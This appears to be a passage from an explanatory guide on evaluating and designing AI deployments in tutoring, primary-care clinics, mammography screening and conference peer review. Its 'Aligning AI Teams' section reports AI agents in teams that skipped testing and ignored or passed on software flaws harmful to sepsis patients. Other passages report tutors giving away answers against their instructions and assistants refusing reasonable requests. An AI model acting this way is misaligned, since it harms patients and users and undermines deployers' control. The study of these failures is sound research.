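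Self-reports can also miss extra work for other people. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, the question about hours saved left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. If AI feedback saves Mr Khan an hour but sends confused pupils to the teaching assistant, the time the assistant spends helping them should be counted too.

### Dropping a project

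By the end of the trial, the head of maths may have spent 40 of her planned 60 hours, and will be reluctant to waste them. She can't get those hours back, so the score for carrying on should count only the 20 that remain. If she still thinks the feedback has a 50% chance of working, finishing it scores 400 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20 = 5, far more than starting anything else on her list. If the trial has cut that chance to 5%, finishing scores 0.5, and she should move on to the school-wide rule, which scores 1.35. The two options score the same when the chance is about 14%.

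The bar for finishing is so low that someone attached to a project can easily convince herself the project has cleared it. So before she starts, she should write down the result that would end the project, and perhaps give a copy to a colleague who doesn't mind reminding her. A result just short of a quarter of a mark might justify one more term with a new end date, but she should allow only one such extension.

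Dropping the project also takes some work. Teachers need to go back to ordinary marking, which is easy if they never stopped doing it in the comparison classes. She should cancel the licence before it renews and ask the supplier to delete the pupils' homework. She should also tell other maths departments what happened, including the numbers, so that they don't spend 40 hours finding out the same thing.

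## What can be changed in the product people use?

The head of maths had a hint-giving tutor at the top of her list until she heard that the supplier might soon build one. If the supplier doesn't deliver, she can still make her own, because a deployer can change at least six parts of a product without retraining the model.

| Part | What goes in | What changes for the user | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
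| System prompt | The assistant's role, its limits, and what to do when someone is stuck | Hints or questions in place of solutions | The model loses track of long or conflicting instructions |
| Reference material | Worked solutions, common mistakes, local rules | Fewer errors, and methods the user recognises | The material is wrong, out of date or missing |
| Defaults | The mode that is on when the user arrives | Users get hints unless they ask for more | The people who need the default most switch it off |
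| Deliberate friction | A step before help, such as showing one's working | Users have to think first | Users give up or open another chatbot |
| Refusals | Things the assistant must not do | No full solutions, or no advice outside its subject | The model gives way, or turns down a reasonable request |
| Handover to a person | A trigger, someone on duty and a record of the conversation | A person takes over when the assistant can't help | Nobody is free, or the trigger misses the people who need it |

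Most of the evidence about these parts comes from tutoring, where researchers can take the assistant away and test what people learned. Other deployers can change the same parts. Air Canada, for instance, could have given its chatbot the actual rule on bereavement fares and had it pass refund questions to a human agent.

### Two tutors built on one model

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI maths tutors at a large high school in Turkey. Both ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025.

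Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, pupils practised by themselves, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled a practice question. Practice and exam scores both counted towards pupils' grades, and independent graders marked the work.

The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with GPT Base, with GPT Tutor, or with only textbooks and notes. GPT Base was a chat window much like ChatGPT. The researchers prompted its model to help with the problem and follow the pupil's instructions carefully, so a pupil who asked for an answer usually got one.

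GPT Tutor looked the same but had a much longer prompt. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* prints it in full for one question. The prompt included instructions to ask for the pupil's working before helping, to begin with as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution. It also included the correct solution and the mistakes teachers expected. For a question about parallel lines, the model had to warn any pupil who gave the slope as 2 that the equation was not yet in the right form.

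| Practice with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no detectable difference) |

Pupils with GPT Base did better in practice but scored about five marks lower in the exam than pupils with a textbook. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and largely removed the harm, but pupils learned no more than they would have from a textbook. Its estimated effect on the exam was a loss of 0.4 marks, give or take about 2.5, so a small harm or a small benefit is possible.

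Pupils who used GPT Base didn't realise they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they had. A school that relied on a pupil survey would therefore have kept either product.

### What the experiment isolates

The two tutors used the same model and chat window, so the difference in results comes from the prompt. Any deployer with access to GPT-4 could have written that prompt, which makes the experiment good evidence that deployers can change results through their own design choices.

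However, the longer prompt changed two things at once, by withholding answers and supplying teachers' solutions. To find out what had gone wrong with GPT Base, Bastani and colleagues asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. Its logical errors lowered pupils' practice scores, but the researchers found no evidence that they lowered scores on the matching exam questions. Arithmetic errors, which pupils should have been able to catch, lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did. Both results suggest that pupils were copying answers without understanding them.

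If so, withholding answers probably protected the exam scores, while the teachers' solutions explain much of GPT Tutor's lead in practice scores. This fits the researchers' estimates that, on problems GPT-4 always got right, GPT Base raised practice scores by about 36 marks and GPT Tutor by about 34.

The experiment can't show what would happen with a newer model. Today's models would get nearly all of these problems right, so a pupil who copied from one would have an excellent practice score and might learn just as little. But a newer model might also explain better, or detect that a pupil was only trying to get the answer. The setting was also unusual, because the exam came straight after practice and the laptops opened only the tutor, while staff watched for pupils who tried to use anything else.

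Unrestricted AI doesn't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed AI, mostly ordinary ChatGPT, scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most used it to explain ideas. The few who had it write for them produced better essays at first, but not a week later. Students chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain part of this. Still, a tutor's restrictions seem to matter most when users would otherwise ask for the answer, as many of the Turkish pupils did.

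A product that costs money should also do more than avoid harm. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) looked for a design that does, in a trial with more than 6,000 US middle-school pupils on a maths practice platform. With AI support, pupils worked more slowly but recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. On a test a week later, the most encouraging results came from combining AI with a rule that pupils show mastery before moving on. Even those gains were only marginally significant, and mostly on material the pupils had practised.

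### When hints get in the way

*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to hesitate before writing the strictest possible prompt, as a head of maths who had read only about the Turkish school might do. The researchers randomly assigned students on an introductory programming course at a US university to one of four assistants, all built on GPT-4o, and analysed results for 132 of them. Two assistants were Socratic, meaning that they replied only with guiding questions. The other two gave brief, direct explanations but no complete code. One assistant of each kind had access to the problem and the student's current code, while the other had access only to the chat.

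| Assistant | Rating for help in finishing the tasks (out of 5) | Students who fully explained a bug afterwards | Students who also used another chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, full context | 4.27 | 67% | 9–15% |
| Direct, chat only | 4.16 | 61% | 9–15% |
| Socratic, chat only | 4.12 | 50% | 9–15% |
| Socratic, full context | 3.53 | 48% | 23% |

Only the differences in ratings were statistically significant. The Socratic assistant with full context got the lowest ratings, although it had all the information it needed to help. Perhaps its questions irritated students more because it could already see their mistake. One student called it "super rigid". The Socratic assistant without context took more than twice as many messages per problem as any of the others, and one student complained that it answered questions with more questions, which they called "circle reasoning".

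These results don't contradict those from Turkey. All four assistants withheld complete solutions, so the trial compared ways of giving hints and had no equivalent of GPT Base. A low rating may also result from useful effort, and the only test of understanding was one question straight after the tasks. The analysis leaves out nearly half of the 254 students who signed up, including any who never used their assistant. But the direct assistants did at least as well on every measure in the table. Someone building a tutor could reasonably start with short explanations and save the questions for pupils who have time for them.

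Products that add friction also have to compete with products that don't. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes a Socratic chatbot that a physics instructor built for a course of about fifteen students. It was excellent for students willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because they, unlike the students in the Turkish study, had an unrestricted model "two browser tabs away".

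### Leaving a way out

One option is to give hints by default but let people see the solution if they choose. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, studied 885 programming students using an assistant that gave hints but also had a "See Solution" button. Teaching staff had told students they were welcome to use it. Across three tasks, half the students never pressed the button, and 14% pressed it in every task.

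So many students kept to the default even though the answer was one click away. Students in the bottom quarter of the course were twice as likely as those in the top quarter to press the button every time. This doesn't show that the button lowered anyone's marks, since weaker students may have needed more help. Some students who pressed it said they were short of time, and others were curious.

One clear advantage of the button over a ban is that the teacher can see who presses it. The head of maths could keep the button but make it prompt for an attempt first, as England's product standards already call for.

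### Instructions that don't hold

Pupils can still get full solutions from a tutor whose prompt forbids them. In tests for *EduGuard* (2026), a programming tutor built on the small model GPT-4o-mini gave away answers in about 23% of cases, and a Socratic tutor built on Meta's Llama did so in about 25%. Each also made things up in roughly one case in six or seven. Stronger models probably follow such instructions better, but a deployer should still try to trick the finished product before giving it to pupils.

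Many teachers don't write prompts that prohibit the assistant from doing anything. *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026) examined prompts from a pilot in US schools. Most described the task in detail, but only 29.8% set any limit on the assistant's behaviour, and 19.6% included an instruction not to give direct answers. The teachers seem to have thought less about what the assistant might do than about what they wanted pupils to do.

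Adding more instructions can cause new problems. Every Learner Everywhere, a US higher education network, describes how an instructor, Crenshaw, kept rewriting her AI tutor's prompt to stop it giving wrong answers. A student pointed out that the model was getting confused by several sets of instructions. They rebuilt the tutor to receive different instructions at different stages of the conversation.

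Simple mistakes are also easy to miss. In GPT Tutor's printed prompt, the pupil is learning about conditional propositions but the question is about parallel lines, probably because someone reused a template. A colleague might catch such a mistake in five minutes by reading the whole prompt aloud with a sample question.

### Bringing in a person

The strictest form of handover puts a person between the assistant and every user. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, tested this with 165 pupils in Years 9 and 10 at five UK schools. LearnLM is a Google model with extra training for teaching. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform gave either a pre-written hint or a live chat. It was decided at random whether a human tutor ran the chat alone or checked and edited messages drafted by LearnLM.

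| Help after a mistake | Correct on the second try | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a tutor checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat helped pupils correct a mistake far better than a fixed hint did. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial had no unsupervised version, so it can't show how LearnLM would have done alone. Google and Eedi also had an interest in a good result.

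The tutors' edits are more useful to someone designing a handover. Tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with no change or a tiny one, such as deleting an emoji. They found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. The most common reason for editing was pacing, which accounted for 44% of edits. LearnLM kept asking good questions after the pupil had understood or lost patience. Another fifth of edits changed the tone.

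Wrong answers are therefore a poor trigger for a handover, at least in school maths with good reference material. Frustration is a better trigger but harder to detect. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) notes that no earlier study had examined whether a restricted tutor changes its help when a student stays stuck. The head of maths can't keep qualified tutors on call every evening, but she could have the assistant stop after three hints on the same step, show a worked example of a similar problem, and add the pupil's name to a list for the next lesson. If the list is too long, she will stop reading it, as happens with automatic alerts in clinics.

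### Do better models make local design less necessary?

The best argument that they do comes from a much larger trial. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) recruited 2,383 adults, most aged 18 to 24, to prepare for the GRE, an admissions test for US graduate schools. Each took a practice test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took another test without help. The researchers used 13 AI tutors and deliberately gave them little guidance.

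AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did. Its results were within 0.6 points of human tutoring, so the researchers considered the two equivalent overall, though not on the verbal questions alone. They detected no difference in learning among the 12 AI tutors they could compare across both subjects, although the average cost of a session ranged from 7 cents to $21.

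In StudentBench, longer prompts didn't clearly help. In an early pilot, average gains were 14.3 points with short prompts and 8.9 with long ones. Two newer models later each did roughly 4 points better with long prompts. None of these differences was statistically reliable, and the groups in the later comparisons studied at different times. The results therefore don't support spending a lot of time perfecting a prompt.

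But even the short prompts told the tutors to teach, "not to hand over answers". The software also gave each tutor the student's earlier mistakes, set practice problems and invited students to try them. The trial didn't compare this fairly well-designed product, even with its modest instructions, with a plain chatbot or with students practising alone, so some of the gain may come from an hour of GRE questions. The researchers also left out AI sessions in which students barely took part, so the average gain may be smaller in a school where some pupils ignore the tutor.

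More capable models haven't reliably produced more learning so far. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled the results of many studies and found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT. The versions it names, 3.5 and 4, are now old, but StudentBench found much the same among recent models. A more capable model can make a product worse if it replies slowly. In StudentBench's maths sessions, every extra ten seconds of waiting was associated with about five fewer messages from the student, and students who sent fewer messages did less successful practice. GPT-5.5 Pro typically took 31 seconds to reply, compared with two for GPT-5.4 mini.

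Better models replace some local work. The Turkish teachers wrote out solutions because GPT-4 got half the problems wrong, and few teachers would need to do that now. Reference material will increasingly cover things a model can't work out, such as the method a class learned or the date of its next test.

Better models help much less with deciding what the product is for. A qualified nurse who asks for a drug dose should get it quickly, with a source, while a student nurse practising the calculation should probably get a hint. Both ask the same question, so someone must tell even a perfect model who is asking and why. Labs may reduce that job to choosing a setting, as OpenAI has begun to do with study mode. The school would have less to write, but would still have to choose the setting and check that pupils learn with it.

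When a new model arrives, the head of maths could run her old prompt and a much shorter one on the same test conversations, and delete any instruction that no longer makes a difference. She should keep the rule about withholding answers unless a paper test shows that pupils learn as much without it.

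## What can be changed in a workflow?

A well-written prompt achieves little if the AI's help arrives too late or nobody reads it. An organisation can change when AI enters a task, whether people have to ask for it, what they must do with its output, and who checks the result. Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, has tried two workflows for the same kind of tool. Researchers have tracked the second from the on-screen alerts through to patient outcomes.

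### A button for second opinions

Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but is not a doctor. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda first gave these officers a tool called AI Consult in February 2024. A clinician who wanted a second opinion pressed a button in the electronic patient record, chose what to ask about, and got written feedback from an OpenAI model.

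The tool's advice was mostly good. Penda's quality team checked 100 cases, rated 85 of the responses 4 or 5 out of 5, and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

Even the 60% figure is probably a peak that use reached late. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed the logs of 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits and averaged 21.7%. Clinicians mostly pressed the button when a case seemed difficult and skipped it when the case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues therefore advise against relying on clinicians to ask for help, because overconfident clinicians won't ask for it.

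In *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a case she saw after Penda replaced the button with automatic alerts. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, but an alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. With the old version, she would have had no reason to press the button.

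### When to interrupt

The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks the record in the background and responds with a colour.

| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing; a tick appears |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | Open the message, or ignore it |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | Acknowledge a pop-up before going on |

Clinicians can keep their original decision even after a red alert.

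Penda had to decide when each check should run. It first considered running checks when a patient leaves for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Penda decided to run them when the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moves on. In testing, Penda found that dismissing a red alert also counted as moving on, so it set off a new check of half-written notes, which could produce another red alert.

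Penda set the alert thresholds mostly through the wording of its prompt, which defines each colour and gives the model examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, always warrant a red alert, because a clinician needs them to choose tests. Penda first treated gaps in the patient's history the same way, but clinicians got far too many alerts. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required much fuller notes than the clinics were used to, so Penda made that threshold more lenient.

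Two of the colours came from watching people use the tool. The earliest design had only red pop-ups, so there was no good way to mention a problem that didn't justify an interruption. It also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

Speed mattered too. When Penda's staff sat with clinicians in every clinic, they found that replies slowed badly when many people used the tool at once, so engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed, and decided that a slower reasoning model's better answers to hard questions were not worth the wait.

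### Getting people to act on the alerts

After a month, the alerts had made little difference. Penda tracked what it called the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with at least one red warning unresolved. For comparison, it also ran the tool invisibly for clinicians who didn't have access to it. The rate began at 35% to 40% in both groups.

In March 2025 Penda started coaching clinicians. It picked a strong clinician at each clinic to show colleagues how to use the tool, and discussed real cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. It also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among colleagues, which surprised many of them. Some clinicians wrote up visits after the patient had collected the medicine, when the alert came too late to help, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

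The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable by then, so coaching can't explain the whole drop. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved improved at first with coaching but then slipped back.

### Fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues used this rollout as an experiment. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study's stated total is 39,849 visits, although the two groups in its breakdown add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

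| Type of error | Reduction in February, before coaching | Reduction from March, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (could be luck) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (could be luck) | 13% |

From March, the tool prevented roughly one treatment error in every 14 visits and one diagnostic error in every 18. Those are large gains for a change that left every decision with the clinician. The median visit was longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0, which would matter in a busy clinic.

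OpenAI paid for the study, and its employees co-wrote it and helped analyse the results. Most of the other authors worked at Penda. Blind ratings protect against some kinds of bias, but the doctors could rate only what clinicians had written down, and the tool encouraged longer notes. A clinician who examined a child's ears but didn't record it would look careless, so some of the improvement may come from fuller notes rather than better care. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict.

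When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those who had seen a clinician with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the rest. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

### From better decisions to better health

The doctors' ratings are a process measure, which records how well people did the work. Patient recovery is an outcome measure. Process measures are popular because every visit provides one and results come quickly, but they are useful only if better work leads to better outcomes.

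Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial at all 16 Penda clinics. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and analysed 9,347. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

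| Step | What the trial found |
|---|---|
| Was the advice sound? | Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate |
| Did clinicians follow it? | Fully in 20% of those cases, partly in 57%, not at all in 23% |
| Were decisions better? | In 2,000 rated records, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI |
| Did patients do better? | Treatment failed for 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

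An odds ratio below 1 favours the AI group. The range in brackets gives the values reasonably compatible with the data. It includes 1, so the trial did not establish that patients benefited.

Some of the benefit was lost between the alert and the decision. The experts thought that clinicians' responses to red alerts were unjustified in 72% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its workflow was closer to February's than to March's. It also began four days after the earlier rollout ended. Some clinicians in the comparison group may have just spent eleven weeks with the tool and kept avoiding the mistakes they had learned to notice, which would have made the difference between the groups smaller.

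More of the benefit may have been lost between the clinician's decision and the patient's outcome. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever get better whatever the clinician does. A condition such as the heart defect Njeri found may also take longer than 14 days to cause trouble.

Outcome measures can mislead as well. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to go elsewhere for care after getting an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than after getting only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had received the antibiotics they wanted. A clinic that judged its staff by how many patients went elsewhere could reward inappropriate prescriptions.

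### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the trial's AI group and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI. The raw odds of failure were slightly higher with AI (an odds ratio of about 1.08), but the adjusted odds were lower (0.77). Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but the most likely cause is that the two groups attended different clinics.

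Suppose, for example, that AI prevents a quarter of failures at each of two clinics, but most of the patients in the AI group attend the clinic where people are sicker.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

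AI does better at each clinic but worse overall. The real trial had similar imbalances because the researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted analysis allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so that a few busy clinicians with unusual results don't dominate.

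The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is still very uncertain. It is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, or from about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Eight more patients had a treatment failure in the AI group than in the comparison group, but readers could easily assume the opposite from NPR's report of a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

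AI Consult may modestly reduce treatment failures, slightly increase them or have no effect, but it probably does not halve them. Reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths during the trial to the tool, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The tool costs about four cents a patient, so a clinic could reasonably keep it to improve decisions, but there is no good evidence yet that patients will recover sooner.

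### Why it would take about 139,000 people

Bilal Mateen, a co-author and chief AI officer of PATH, the health nonprofit that sponsored the trial, told NPR that treatment failures "are just too rare in primary care". He estimated that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The trial recorded 196 failures. If the tool had no effect, each failure would be about equally likely to occur in either group, and the gap between the groups would typically be around 14 (the square root of 196) by chance alone. A tool that prevented one failure in eight would avoid only about 12, so the trial could not reliably distinguish its effect from chance.

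Researchers can estimate how many patients they need from a standard formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool:

patients in each group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With 7.85 in the formula, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. The difference between the rates is squared, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients. Agweyu and colleagues aimed to enrol 9,000 patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. For a fall from 2% to 1.75%, the formula gives about 46,000 patients in each group. Agweyu and colleagues also assumed that a trial like this needs 1.5 times as many, because patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, which brings the total for both groups to about 139,000. NPR doesn't report what difference Mateen had in mind, but preventing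 one failure in eight would fit his figure.

Penda would need several months of visits from all its clinics to reach that number, and a single clinic would need years. Most organisations will therefore have to judge a workflow by process measures. They can still check each step, as Penda did when it found that good alerts were being ignored.

### Letting AI decide how many people check

Breast screening in Sweden shows another way to build AI into a workflow. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, with about a tenth of scans at each score.

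| AI score | Radiologists who read the scan | Help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |

Earlier research had found that 87% to 90% of the cancers detected at screening were in scans with a score of 10, so the second radiologist's time went where it was most likely to help. As precautions, the researchers had radiologists look at each scan before seeing the marks, and allowed only those with more than two years' experience to read a scan alone.

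Among the first 80,033 women, the new AI workflow required 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 required by the usual one. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other group, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both.

Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and tend to be more dangerous. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for 105,934 women. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a range of 0.65 to 1.18.

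ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction. The range includes no reduction at all, so the trial didn't show one. But it didn't need to. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for less work, and the top of the range was 18%.

Interval cancers are even rarer than treatment failures in Nairobi, but this trial's result was much clearer because its question was easier to answer. The main benefit was saved work, which is easy to count, and the researchers only had to show that outcomes had not become much worse. An organisation that wants to test a workflow might look for a similar change. It would still need to check the thresholds on its own cases, because the Swedish radiologists were mostly very experienced, all worked in one unit, and used one AI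 system with one make of scanner. The trial also changed the number of readers and added the marks at the same time, so it can't show which change helped the radiologists find more cancers.

### Comments that arrive after the work is done

AI can also give peer reviewers feedback on their reviews. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI research conference, asks volunteers to review thousands of papers, and authors often complain that the reviews are vague. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that commented on reviews for the 2025 conference. About an hour after someone submitted a review, the system could privately suggest more specific criticism or politer wording, or point to a passage the reviewer had missed. Reviewers were free to ignore the feedback. Whether they may use AI to write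 the review itself depends on the conference's rules.

Zou and Thakkar report in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the conference's own summary, that 18,946 reviews received feedback. The figure in the paper's abstract, more than 20,000, is slightly too high. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews. Of the selected reviews, 2,692 needed no comments and another 829 got none because the AI's suggestions failed automated quality tests.

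Reviewers revised 5,031 of those 18,946 reviews, or 27%. But reviewers in the comparison group revised 9.4% of theirs without prompting, so the feedback accounts for at most about 17 percentage points. A stricter comparison counts every review selected for feedback, including those that never got any. Reviewers revised at least 22% of these, 13 points more than in the comparison group.

It is harder to tell how much better the reviews became. Two researchers compared old and new versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in 89 of 100 cases. However, all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't apply to everyone who got feedback. Authors' replies were 6% longer, possibly because they had more to respond to. Acceptance rates did not change significantly, and nobody measured whether the conference chose better papers.

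Nearly three-quarters of reviewers who got comments didn't revise their reviews. Some may have disagreed with the comments, but the timing probably also discouraged revision, because the comments arrived after reviewers had submitted their reviews and perhaps moved on. People who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise. Penda had run into the same problem when its alerts came after the patient had left for the pharmacy. A conference could show its comments before a reviewer presses "submit", although more interruptions might make it harder to find volunteers.

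### Who is responsible for the whole

When several people or AI systems share a job, each can do their own part well while nobody checks the result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* using AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. They gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same model.

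One job was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but they couldn't achieve both. In a test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

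With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams of agents than for software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for two less capable ones. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a team's behaviour is hard to predict from the model alone.

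Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, and when they saw that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. In a statistical analysis, those differences accounted for about 84% of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap on the news job.

The researchers then tried several remedies for the sepsis teams.

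| Change to the team | Did it close the gap? |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work | No, even when told to look for safety problems |
| Every programmer is told that safety is their responsibility | No |
| A shared group chat | Partly, with two of the models |
| A written safety specification | A little, and not consistently |
| One named safety lead who can change any part of the software | Often |
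| The safety lead and the specification together | Yes, the most reliable |

The most useful comparison for workflow design is between the second and fifth rows. Giving one agent responsibility and the power to fix things often worked, while telling everyone to take responsibility didn't. The safety lead made the team choose more as a single agent would, but it didn't make the software better at everything, since catching more cases also cost more.

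These simulations used models from one company, and people may behave differently from AI agents. But psychologists have studied diffusion of responsibility in people since the 1960s, and it may have occurred when WhatsApp spread the review of AI fixes across the organisation.

In the first month of Penda's rollout of AI Consult, an infant with a fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. At the time, alerts did not reliably appear on clinicians' screens, and Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen these. A named lead might not have prevented the death. But a software supplier, a quality team and a busy clinician could each assume that one of the others is responsible for making sure alerts reach the screen.

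The head of maths has a smaller version of the problem if AI drafts feedback, Mr Khan checks the mathematics and class teachers hand it back. Every step could be done properly and pupils could still get comments they can't understand. She should name one person to read a few finished comments every week, ask pupils what they understood from them, and stop the process if they understood nothing.

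## What can be changed by an organisation's rules and contracts?

A teacher who reads a few finished comments every week may stop when she gets busy, and her replacement may never hear that she did it. The check is more likely to last if the school makes it a written rule. Organisations have four main tools for making such practices last. Internal rules govern their own staff, members or volunteers. Staged permission gives an AI system more freedom as evidence about it builds up. Purchasing conditions bind a supplier, and collective agreements bind employers who have negotiated with a union.

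| Tool | Who can adopt it | When it takes effect | How to check compliance | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal rule | Anyone in charge of staff, members or volunteers | When they announce it | Spot checks, audits, reports from colleagues | Retraining, discipline or exclusion |
| Staged permission | Whoever could otherwise forbid the use, such as a regulator or head teacher | One stage at a time | Review of every output at first, then of samples | A return to closer review, or an end to the permission |
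| Purchasing condition | A buyer, or several buyers together | When both sides sign | Tests on the buyer's own cases, records from the supplier | Withheld payment, termination or damages, if the contract allows them |
| Collective agreement | A union and one or more employers | Usually when members ratify it | Notices from employers, complaints from members | A formal grievance, then often arbitration |

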